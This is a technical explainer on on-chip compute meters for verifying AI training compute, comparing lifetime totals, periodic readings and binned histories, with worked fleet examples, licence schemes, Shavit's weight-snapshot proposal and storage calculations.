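# Time resolution of on-chip compute counters: lifetime totals, periodic readings and binned histories

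## What does an on-chip compute meter record, and why record time?

An on-chip compute meter is a proposed component of AI chips that would count the arithmetic a chip performs and keep the count where the chip's user cannot reset or lower it. Researchers in AI governance have suggested such meters so that a regulator or treaty body could check how much computing went into training an AI model without relying on the developer's word. The simplest meter would store only the total since the chip's manufacture, while others would also record when the computing took place.

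The chips discussed here are accelerators, which are processors, such as data-centre GPUs and TPUs, whose circuits suit the arithmetic of neural networks. That arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A FLOP count measures the amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. A chip's top speed depends on the number format. NVIDIA's A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, according to the specifications cited in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). A meter's designers therefore have to decide which operations to count and how to weight them. Questions about recording time are the same whichever unit they choose.

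### Compute thresholds in law

A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. Legislators use its size to pick out models that deserve closer attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives several reasons for doing so. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the amount of compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can potentially check it without seeing the model. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold mainly affects the best-funded developers. The researchers acknowledge that training compute is an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute and some recent gains come from letting a model compute for longer when it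 answers. They still consider it better than the other measures available before a model's release.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its provider rebuts the presumption. The Commission can amend this threshold as technology changes, but it was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Both laws add up compute from separate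 stages of a model's training.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the US federal government and the UK and found that all of them relied on compute figures reported by developers. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures or detecting undisclosed runs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies a role in verifying it. Verification of compute is still underdeveloped, but SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model meets it. A compute meter would be one way to make such verification possible.

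### From performance counter to meter

AI chips already have counters that record their activity. Ansari notes that the NVIDIA H100 has counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power consumption. Engineers use these performance counters to find out why a program runs slowly, and operators, the companies that own or run the chips, use them to spot idle hardware. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate how much of a chip's peak arithmetic rate is in use, whatever the number format. The estimate combines the clock frequency with a reading from NVIDIA's monitoring software of how busy the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits are. An operator can collect it across a whole fleet without modifying anyone's programs.

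The raw measurement is largely available, but the counters are not protected from tampering. A user can control a performance counter directly and reset it to zero, which is useful for debugging but means the count can't be trusted as evidence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that a secure meter must be outside the user's control and that resets must be possible only when the rules allow them, such as when a licence is renewed.

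The count also has to survive a loss of power, or an operator could erase it by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out if rewritten often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest copying the running count to flash at intervals, perhaps once an hour, and using a capacitor to supply enough charge for a last copy if the power fails.

A meter also differs from a gauge, which shows a present state, such as current power draw, and misses whatever happens between samples. A meter keeps a running total, so the difference between two readings includes everything the chip did between them. NVIDIA's management library has one query for present power and another for total energy. The energy query is closer to a meter, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that NVIDIA specifies no accuracy for it on the A100's generation of chips.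 A counter that is good enough for running a data centre may not be good enough for a legal dispute.

### How a verifier can trust a reading

A verifier (the regulator, treaty body or auditor who reads the record) will often receive the number through the operator's own computers, so it needs some assurance that the number came from the chip and that nobody changed it on the way. O'Gara and colleagues describe the standard cryptographic solution. The chip generates a pair of matching keys. The private key never leaves a security module on the chip, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin. The chip signs each report of its count with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered even one digit of the report.

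An operator could still present a genuine reading from last month as today's. The verifier can prevent this by sending a fresh random number with each request and requiring the chip to sign that number along with the count. A clock on the chip could also supply dates. O'Gara and colleagues discuss real-time clocks, which follow calendar time rather than time since the chip last started, though mainly as a way to make licences expire.

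A valid signature proves where a count came from, but not that it is correct. If an attacker corrupts the signal between the arithmetic circuits and the security module, the chip will sign a false number, and an attacker who extracts the private key can sign any number. The operator has physical possession of the chip and may have a strong motive to tamper with it, which makes this a harder setting than those most security hardware was designed for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that resourceful adversaries can modify or virtualise today's GPUs, and looks for signs of use in timing and memory behaviour that would remain observable without trusted counters. These signs are statistical, though, and a poor substitute for an exact total.

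### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms for AI governance and classed on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The survey cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop the mechanism, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take another four years. By this estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, metered chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

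Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest adapts the existing performance counters, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile operator because firmware can reach those counters. Another design, by James Petrie, scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block permits a set amount of computation, then stops its part of the chip until it receives new authorisation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but no single protective boundary surrounds them.

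*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. It would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions would pass. Trying to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, and expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari points out that nobody has yet published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor.

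Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and the enclosed design for international agreements. O'Gara and colleagues caution that the components for both exist in other products, but their makers designed them against milder threats, and someone still has to test them against an owner who wants to cheat. The long lead time also affects time resolution, because designers fix the amount of protected memory when they lay out the chip. They must therefore decide, years before a verifier reads the chip's history, how detailed that history can be.

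### Why a total needs dates

A legal threshold applies to the training of one model, but a meter counts everything the chip does: training runs, failed experiments, answering users' questions, and work for customers who have nothing to do with AI. The metered total can therefore differ greatly from the compute used to train any one model.

In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 chips, each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly three times that of an A100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume that each sustains 40 per cent of its peak in training, or 4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The fleet then sustains 4×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 3.46×10²³ FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run on the full fleet reaches the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 289 days.

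Now suppose the same fleet spends a year at the same rate on hundreds of small, unrelated jobs. Its meters will advance by 1.26×10²⁶ FLOP, exceeding both thresholds, although no single model comes close to either. The meters would advance by the same amount if the fleet spent the year training one very large model.

Recording time lets a verifier compare the count with a declared training run. If a developer declares that a run began on 1 March and ended on 30 March, the verifier can compare the computing the chips did between those dates (the run window) with the declared figure. Erben and colleagues propose cross-checks of this general kind, in which an estimate of training compute based on the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran is compared with one based on the model's size and the amount of training data. A meter would replace the assumed speed and running time with a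 measurement.

They treat the search for undeclared runs as a separate problem, in which the verifier has no run window to start from. The verifier can look for a stretch of heavy computing that the operator's declared activities do not explain. A dated record could show that such a stretch occurred, but not what the chips were computing, because a meter does not label the work it measures. Even in a declared window, the metered figure may include other work the chips did in the same weeks.

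An alternative that would avoid dates altogether is the guarantee processor of Petrie and colleagues, which is meant to support claims about a particular model, for example that its training took less than a stated number of FLOP. If that worked, the verifier would not have to infer a training run from its timing. But the hardware would have to do much more than a plain counter with dates, because it would have to follow a computation across thousands of chips and track which results went into which model.

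### Three kinds of record

Let r(t) be the rate, in FLOP/s, at which a chip computes at time t, with t = 0 at manufacture. The **lifetime total** C(t) is the sum of that rate up to time t:

C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ r(s) ds

The chip stores one number, which can only grow. The verifier adds up the numbers from every chip in a fleet to get the fleet's total.

A **periodic reading** is a dated and signed copy of C(t). With readings from times t₁ and t₂, the verifier can calculate the computing done between them, C(t₂) − C(t₁). The chip still needs only one counter, since the verifier can keep the old readings. But if nobody reads the meter on 1 March, nobody can recover that day's value from the counter later.

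A **binned history** removes that dependence, because the chip itself divides time into fixed intervals, or bins, and stores the computing done in each. With a bin width of w, bin k contains

B(k) = C(k·w) − C((k−1)·w)

A bin might be a second, an hour or a day wide. Memory is finite, so the chip eventually has to overwrite or merge its oldest bins. The retention period is how far back the stored history reaches.

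One chip from the example fleet is idle for its first ten days, trains for the next five and is then idle through day 30. Its lifetime total on day 30 is 1.73×10²⁰ FLOP, but five days of training at any point in the month, or light use throughout, could give the same total. An extra reading at the end of day 15 would show that all the work fell in the first half. Daily bins would contain ten zeros, five entries of 3.46×10¹⁹ FLOP and fifteen zeros, which places the work on days 11 to 15. Hourly bins would also show whether the chip had stopped for an afternoon on day 12.

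The coarser records can be calculated from the finer ones. Adding up consecutive bins gives the difference between two readings taken at the bins' outer edges, and adding up every bin since manufacture gives the lifetime total. A daily figure cannot be split into hours afterwards, so a designer who chooses wide bins loses that detail permanently. Narrow bins keep it, but they need more memory and reveal more about what the operator's customers do.

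## What can a lifetime total show, and what do periodic readings add?

A lifetime total is the cheapest record to keep, and it supports one firm conclusion: a chip cannot have given a training run more computing than it has done since manufacture. If a run used only chips whose meters the verifier has read at time t, its compute R satisfies

R ≤ C₁(t) + C₂(t) + … + Cₙ(t)

The bound holds whatever the chips computed and whenever they computed it, so the verifier doesn't need dates, a declaration from the operator or an estimate of how efficiently the chips ran. Without meters, a verifier who knew only the number of chips and their age would have to assume that every chip had always run at peak speed. For the example fleet, that means 8.64×10²³ FLOP a day, so after 12 days the verifier could no longer rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. With meters, that point comes after 29 days of continuous training,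 or later if the chips have been idle for some of the time.

The sum has to include every chip that could have taken part. Suppose the operator presents 9,800 of the 10,000 meters after a year and reports that the other chips broke. At peak speed, each missing chip could have done 3.15×10²² FLOP in that year, and all 200 together could have done 6.3×10²⁴, more than half the EU threshold. The verifier has to add this amount to the bound unless the operator can produce the broken chips or their last signed readings.

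### How the bound loses its force

The count only grows, so the bound loosens with every day of use. In the year of small jobs, the example fleet's total reached 1.26×10²⁶ FLOP without any large run. A total above a threshold therefore means that the meters can no longer rule out a breach, but it isn't evidence that one occurred.

An operator can tighten the bound again by explaining what the computing was used for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a registry of what a data centre's chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. With metered totals, if the operator proves that an amount V went to other work, a hidden run cannot exceed the total minus V.

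As the fleet ages, the operator must account for a larger share of its computing to rule out a hidden run. After one year the example operator must account for 92 per cent to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and 21 per cent to rule out one of 10²⁶. After three years the figures are 97 and 74 per cent. Checking the entries is also hard. One method Scher and Thiergart discuss is to repeat part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, a requirement they call "a tall order".

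The total is still important in such a scheme because it helps a verifier detect omitted workloads. In one design from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), trusted software on the chips issues a certificate for each workload, along with the amount of computing it used. If an operator withheld the certificate for a forbidden run, a verifier who knew the total would find that the certificates did not add up to it. The proposal suggests inferring the total from the number of chips and the operator's claim to have run them almost continuously, whereas a meter would measure it.

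A chip total cannot by itself show which model the computing was used for. Certificates and registries supply that link. The guarantee processors proposed by Petrie and colleagues would do so with "receipts". Each processor would attach a running FLOP count to the intermediate results it passes on. Tracing the receipts back to the model's random starting weights, and adding them up without double counting, would give the compute used to produce one set of finished weights.

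### Where a total is enough

Some checks need only a lifetime total. If 10,000 recently delivered chips have a combined count of 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody has trained a 10²⁵ FLOP model on them alone. If an operator declares a chip to be an unused spare, its total should be little higher than the count from its factory tests.

A rule could also cap the computing a chip may do in its lifetime, and a lifetime total is the record needed to enforce it. But the cap would have to be very low to prevent large runs. To guarantee that 10,000 chips together cannot exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, a regulator would have to limit each to 10²¹ FLOP, which the example chip would reach after 29 days of training. If an operator might pool 100,000 chips, the limit falls to 2.9 days of training, and few buyers would accept a data-centre chip with limits this low.

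A renewable allowance is more practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set FLOP quotas and issue licences to the chips' operators. A chip that exhausts its quota would shut down or severely slow down until its operator got another licence. The regulator could refuse renewal if the risks had changed, even long after the chip left the factory.

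*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the simplest detailed design. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any it has accepted before. It stores the licence number in permanent memory, so that nobody can use the same file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

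Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and because they closely track the time a chip is in use. A limit on cycles still limits FLOP. The example licence in the proposal allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, that is 7.7 days of use, in which one of our example chips could do at most 6.7×10²⁰ FLOP. A full set of 10,000 such licences would permit at most 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so a run could reach the EU threshold in two rounds but not in one.

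If a power failure resets a counter that counts up, the verifier loses its evidence, whereas counting down shifts the loss to the operator. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance, and the operator has to ask for more. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the same behaviour to each of the thousands of small security blocks described earlier. Each block powers on with an allowance of zero and issues a new random number, and the next licence must contain a signature for that number.

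O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much one licence should allow, since smaller allowances give the regulator more control but make owners renew more often. Memory also limits how small the allowance can be, because Petrie's 2024 design might have only tens or hundreds of spare permanent bits on an existing chip to record used licences. With 100 licences for a five-year life, each would have to last at least 18 days.

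The regulator's list of issued licences partly dates a chip's work, because by 1 June the chip cannot have done more work than the licences issued by then allow. But an owner could collect licences in spring and use them in autumn, so the list does not show when the work took place. To prevent stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed proof that the chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. Each renewal would amount to a reading of the meter, taken after a set amount of work rather than a set amount of time.

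### Readings at regular times

Suppose that a verifier reads the lifetime total at times 0, w, 2w and so on. The differences between neighbouring readings are exactly the amounts B(k) that a history with bin width w would store, and adding those amounts together recovers the readings:

C(k·w) = C(0) + B(1) + B(2) + … + B(k)

A verifier who has every weekly reading of the lifetime total knows exactly as much as one who has a history in weekly bins with the same boundaries, but taking readings requires the chip to store only one number.

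Periodic readings also keep earlier work out of the upper bound on a run's size. A run that lies wholly between two readings can't have used more compute than the difference between them. If the example fleet works steadily for 60 days between readings, the difference is 2.07×10²⁵ FLOP. To exclude a 10²⁵ FLOP run inside those 60 days, the operator has to account for 52 per cent of that difference, compared with 97 per cent of the lifetime total after three years.

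The readings need not be evenly spaced. A cloud provider could take one whenever a customer starts or stops renting a group of chips, and the difference between the two readings would be the amount of computing that customer did. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits of each customer's cumulative FLOP, perhaps only for customers who exceed a set number of GPU-hours in a quarter. Providers would calculate this total by multiplying peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and number of chips. A provider that has not measured utilisation could use a default value.

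That default can greatly affect the estimate. For 1,000 of our example chips rented for 90 days, an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent gives 3.1×10²⁴ FLOP. If the customer's software actually reached 55 per cent, the total would be 4.3×10²⁴. Two meter readings per chip would give the actual total.

### When a reading goes missing

Periodic readings are no longer equivalent to bins if the verifier misses one. In this example, the fleet does a little work in the first week, trains at its full sustained rate in the second, is idle in the third and does light work in the fourth.

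| End of week | Fleet total (10²⁴ FLOP) | Computing since the previous reading (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 2.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 0.50 |

Without the reading at the end of week 2, the verifier sees the total rise by 2.42×10²⁴ between the ends of weeks 1 and 3. The total still includes all the computing, but the verifier knows less precisely when it happened. The fleet might have trained for one full week and sat idle for the other, or worked at half speed throughout. A late reading loses less information than a missing one. If the verifier takes the week 2 reading a day late, the two intervals last eight and six days, and the readings still show that the heavy work came first.

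A meter that returned to zero after each reading would be much less reliable than one that kept a running total. Robust Perception's *How does a Prometheus counter work*, a guide to a widely used monitoring program, explains that if software resets a counter when reading it, a failed transmission loses the whole interval. If the counter keeps running, the next successful reading includes what the failed one would have reported. When two monitoring systems read and reset the same counter, each records only about half of the increments. With a running total, two rival governments could both read the same chip and get consistent answers.

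Readings may be missed because a network or machine fails, but an operator could also cause the failure to make it harder to tell when the chip was used. A verifier can respond by requesting another reading immediately and treating repeated failures as grounds for a visit.

The designs differ in who begins a record, what supplies its date and who keeps it.

| Record | What triggers an entry | What dates it | Who keeps it | Effect of lost contact |
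|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic readings | A request from the verifier | The verifier's clock | The verifier | Neighbouring intervals merge |
| Binned history | The end of each bin | The chip's clock | The chip, for the retention period | None, if contact resumes within the retention period |
| Countdown allowance | The chip running short of work it may do | The regulator's clock, when it issues a licence | The regulator | The chip eventually halts |

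With periodic readings, the verifier does not have to trust a clock that the operator holds. The chip signs its count together with the verifier's random number, so it must have taken the reading after the verifier sent the request and before the reply arrived. An operator could delay passing the request to the chip. An hour's delay leaves the example fleet's reading uncertain by up to 1.4×10²² FLOP, or 0.14 per cent of the EU threshold, and a day's delay raises that to 3.5 per cent. A deadline for replies keeps this uncertainty small.

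Periodic readings require regular contact with the site. Many secure data centres have no outside network connection, so someone would have to carry each request in and each reply out. A binned history suits such a site better if the counter's clock is trustworthy and its memory survives power cuts.

### Running totals and sampled gauges

Much of what data centres already record about their chips comes from gauges, which show current values. Even frequent samples of a gauge are not equivalent to a counter, which keeps a running total. Google's *Practical Alerting*, a chapter on how the company monitors its servers, compares a counter to the number of kilometres a car has driven and a gauge to its speed or remaining fuel.

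Power readings on some NVIDIA GPUs leave out much of the time between updates. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs with a program that alternates between heavy work and idleness at a controlled rate. They compared the reported power with the known pattern of work and, for the cards they had on hand, with an external power meter. The A100 updated its reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covered only the latest 25, so three quarters of the time went unmeasured. The same was true of the H100's "instant" reading, while its default reading gave an average over one second. On the older V100, half the time went unmeasured.

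A chip might repeatedly draw 400 watts for 75 milliseconds and then 100 watts for 25. Its true average is 325 watts, but a sensor that measured only during the 25-millisecond periods would report 100. In Yang and colleagues' tests on an A100, a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds produced errors with a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. They reduced this to below 5 per cent by inserting short delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the work. A verifier cannot count on whoever runs the program to cooperate in doing this.

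They also found a steady error of about 5 per cent in the power reading itself, or 35 watts on a card that draws 700 watts. NVIDIA's documentation gives the error as 5 watts.

Engineers who need energy figures prefer NVIDIA's cumulative energy counter where the card has one. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) subtracts one reading of that counter from another because power averaged over a second cannot resolve short bursts of work. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) does the same and treats the counter as exact for its purpose. It uses sampled power only for cards that lack the counter, including the researchers' own workstation cards.

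*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) is more cautious about the counter and cites Yang and colleagues' finding that the power sensor in the A100 and H100 is active only a quarter of the time. That finding comes from power readings, so it applies to the energy counter only if the same sensor feeds both. If it does, the counter adds up samples that cover only a quarter of the time. The designer of a compute meter can avoid this problem by counting every operation in the arithmetic circuits, instead of sampling how busy they are and multiplying by time.

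Small experiments have estimated training FLOP by adding up polled telemetry. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small GPU, an estimator based on power and memory activity had an average error of 4.5 per cent over 21 imitation training jobs. A follow-up ran 88 jobs on two V100s, polling each card's power twice a second. It used two thirds of the jobs to calibrate the estimator. On the rest, the median error was 12.9 per cent with power alone, and 10.4 per cent with a small neural network that also took in memory and interconnect traffic.

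According to Yang and colleagues' figures, two readings a second from a V100 cover 2 per cent of the time. That is enough when the work is steady and the operator is honest. When the experimenter wrote jobs to deceive the estimator, the median error rose to about 25 per cent, and the estimate for the worst job was 41 per cent too low. An operator who could repeat that worst case at full scale could train a model with 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP and appear to have used only 10²⁵.

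### Shavit's weight snapshots

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an influential early proposal for monitoring AI chips, suggested recording what the chips were training rather than counting their operations. A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each chip in a large run holds some of them in its memory. At random moments, the firmware would pause the chip's work, copy those weights to the operator's storage and save a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy.

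Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint they found, the operator would have to provide the matching weights and a transcript of the training that produced them, including the data and settings. A neutral computing cluster could then repeat parts of the training to check that the transcript was genuine, without revealing the operator's secrets to the inspectors. The transcript would show the size of the run and much else that a compute meter cannot record, such as the kind of data the developer used.

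The pauses slow the chips down, and other chips in the same run may have to wait, so Shavit wanted snapshots to be as rare as possible. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, at random and independently of one another, the chance of at least one in d days is

1 − e^(−f·d)

A chip that takes one snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1) has a 95 per cent chance of recording a 30-day training run and a 63 per cent chance of recording a 10-day run.

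The number of chips to inspect depends on how likely a randomly chosen chip is to hold such a snapshot. Let H be the size of the run in FLOP, a the FLOP one chip can do in a day, T the length of the run in days and C the number of chips the operator owns. The run then needs H/(a·T) chips, which is a fraction H/(a·T·C) of the stock. To find at least one incriminating snapshot with probability p, inspectors must examine s chips in every monitoring period of Tₘ days:

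s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(a·T·C))·(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ/T)

Snapshots taken before a run reaches H don't prove that the run reached H, since the developer could have stopped it after the last snapshot. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least 2H.

Shavit's results include a projected language model that needs 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP to train, almost exactly the EU threshold. Training it would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. With f = 0.1, monthly monitoring and a 90 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 7 chips a year if the operator owned 1,000, 771 if it owned 100,000 and about 77,200 if it owned 10 million. In the 100,000-chip case, a random chip has a 0.314 per cent chance of being in the run and, if it is, a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot. The combined chance is about 0.3 per cent per chip, so examining 771 chips gives a 90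 per cent chance of finding at least one snapshot.

Using fewer chips for longer would barely help the operator avoid detection. Each inspection would be less likely to hit one of the chips used, but there would be more inspections before the run ended. If the operator with 100,000 chips finished the same run in 30 days on about 3,800 of them, the formula gives a required rate of 758 inspections a year. Stretching the run to a full year raises that to 771, less than 2 per cent more. Shavit tested runs stretched up to a hundredfold, with the original run using up to a fifth of all the chips, and found that the chance of detection fell by less than 5 per cent in every case. This assumes that inspections continue throughout the longer run and that every chip involved has recorded a snapshot.

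The snapshots must come at random times because a copy of memory, like a power reading, captures only the present state. An operator who knew that a snapshot was due at noon could load different weights just before it and restore the real ones just after. By contrast, a verifier can publish the timetable for reading a running total years in advance, because stopping work before a reading hides nothing. If the operator stops the chip at 11:59, the count already includes everything it did before then, and the next reading will include whatever it does after noon.

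Physical inspections should still be unannounced, because an operator might have tampered with the meters. Shavit's sampling argument applies to these inspections too. To hide a 10²⁵ FLOP run over one year, the operator of the example fleet would have to falsify the meters of about 793 of its 10,000 chips. If an inspector can reliably recognise a falsified meter, examining 28 chips at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one.

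## How does a chip keep a binned history, and how much storage does it need?

To keep a binned history, a chip needs a counter, a clock and some protected memory. Suppose the bins are an hour wide. The counter adds up operations as the arithmetic circuits perform them. Every hour, on the hour, the clock triggers a small control circuit, which copies the counter's value while the chip keeps computing. The circuit subtracts the value it copied an hour earlier and writes the difference into the next slot in memory. After filling the last slot, it goes back to the first and overwrites the oldest bin. Engineers call this a ring buffer. Its retention period is the number of slots multiplied by the bin width, so 720 hourly slots hold the last 30 days.

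While the clock runs without interruption, the bins need no time labels. If the newest hourly bin closed at 15:00 today, the one before it closed at 14:00, and so on back to the oldest. After an interruption, the chip has to store a new date. The counter never resets to zero, so a verifier can check that the bins add up to the change in the running total.

Electricity meters have worked this way for years. *Standing Issue 48 Gap Analysis* (2013), by Elexon, the company that administers the rules of Britain's wholesale electricity market, compares two meter specifications. One required meters to store dated values for the 48 half-hours of each day for at least 20 days, while the other specified storage of half-hourly data for 3 or 13 months. Elexon's *Balancing and Settlement Code* sets minimum storage periods of 250 or 450 days for some meters. At 8 bytes a bin, 450 days of half-hourly values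 take up 173 kB.

### Why the bins must stay in order

A chip could save memory by recording how long it ran at each level of utilisation, but not when. It might have ten counters, one for the hours it spent at 0 to 10 per cent of peak speed, another for 10 to 20 per cent, and so on. Together they form a histogram of utilisation, and the chip would need only those ten numbers however long it ran.

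For the chip that trained for five days in an otherwise idle month, the histogram would show 600 idle hours and 120 hours at about 40 per cent of peak. It would look the same if the five days fell at the end of the month, or if the chip had worked for four hours on each of thirty nights. The histogram shows that the chip worked hard at some point, which the lifetime total might not, but it doesn't show when.

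### Counter width and overflow

A 64-bit counter wraps to zero after about 1.8×10¹⁹ counts. If it counted each FLOP individually, it would wrap after about 5.1 hours on a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or after 12.8 hours at the example chip's sustained training speed. A verifier who read it once a day could not tell how many times it had wrapped between readings.

The designer can add more bits or count in larger units. A counter that covers five years at peak speed, or 1.58×10²³ FLOP, needs 78 bits if it counts single FLOP but only 38 bits if it counts units of 10¹² FLOP. At peak speed, the chip completes one such unit every millisecond, so an hourly bin holds at most 3.6 million units, which fit into 22 bits. Any remainder carries over into the next bin, so rounding errors do not build up.

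Software that reads the counter can introduce errors. Some H100s reported 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 corrected memory errors, the largest number that 64 bits can hold, because of a miscalculation that a new driver fixed, according to Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value*. A verifier can catch errors of that size by comparing each bin with the most work the chip could have done in that interval.

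### Five years of bins

The table gives the storage for a five-year history at 8 bytes a bin, which leaves room for a date or a warning flag beside the count. The last column compares the number of transistors needed to hold that history in SRAM, a fast on-chip memory, with the 80 billion that Ansari gives for an H100. It uses the usual figure of six transistors per bit.

| Bin width | Bins in five years | Bits the count needs | Storage per chip | Storage for 10,000 chips | Share of an H100's transistors |
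|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 1,826 | 27 | 15 kB | 150 MB | 0.001% |
| Hour | 43,830 | 22 | 350 kB | 3.5 GB | 0.02% |
| Minute | 2.6 million | 16 | 21 MB | 210 GB | 1.3% |
| Second | 158 million | 10 | 1.26 GB | 12.6 TB | 76% |

Packing the counts tightly would reduce the hourly history to 121 kB and the per-second history to 197 MB. Five years of per-second history would still take up about 12 per cent of the chip's transistors, so it belongs in a separate flash chip, where a gigabyte costs little.

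Sending the data is easy at any of these widths. The whole fleet produces 80 kB a second with one-second bins, which a home internet connection could carry, and 1.9 MB a day with hourly bins. But the chip has to sign its bins in batches, because a signature under ML-DSA-87, a scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, is 4,627 bytes long. Signing every hourly bin separately would add 203 MB to a 350 kB history.

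### Protected memory is the scarce resource

The history is useful as evidence only if the operator cannot rewrite it, and security chips have very little memory with that protection. Many PCs contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that guards keys and counters. Trusted Computing Group's draft *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires a TPM to offer at least 11,026 bytes for general data, and a sample allocation gives 8,000 of those to a single certificate. If a meter could use all 11,026 bytes, it could store 57 days of hourly bins or 3.8 years of daily ones. The designer of an AI chip could include far more protected memory.

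A chip can keep a longer history in ordinary memory outside the protected area if it can detect changes to the data. The Trusted Computing Group profile includes an optional connection to such memory. A TPM that uses it must encrypt the data it writes there, apart from some public descriptions, and report an error if anyone has altered the data.

This does not stop an operator from copying the external memory in January and putting the copy back in June. The copy would be genuine but would lack five months of bins. Under the profile, detecting such a rollback is optional. A compute meter could detect it by keeping a version number in protected memory and raising it with every write, so that January's copy would carry an outdated number. The lifetime total should stay in protected memory too. If the operator then destroys the external memory, the verifier loses the dates but still knows how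 much computing the chip has done.

### Surviving a power cut

GPUs already save some records across restarts. According to NVIDIA's *Data Persistence*, a GPU loses its accounting data on individual programs when the driver unloads, but keeps whatever is in the InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the board. The InfoROM contains a "blackbox" record, and NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_last_bbx_flush_time* describes a command that reports when the GPU last saved it and how long that took. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2026), the blackbox data include the total number of seconds the GPU has had its driver loaded, which is a lifetime total of time rather than computing. Permanent storage alone doesn't make a record trustworthy, because an administrator can reset even the long-term error counters with a command listed in the manual for NVIDIA's monitoring tool.

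O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly copies to flash. If the capacitor fails to power the last copy, up to an hour of work is lost from the record. One such loss is small, but an operator who had disabled the capacitors could keep the record from ever growing by cutting the power 59 minutes into every hour.

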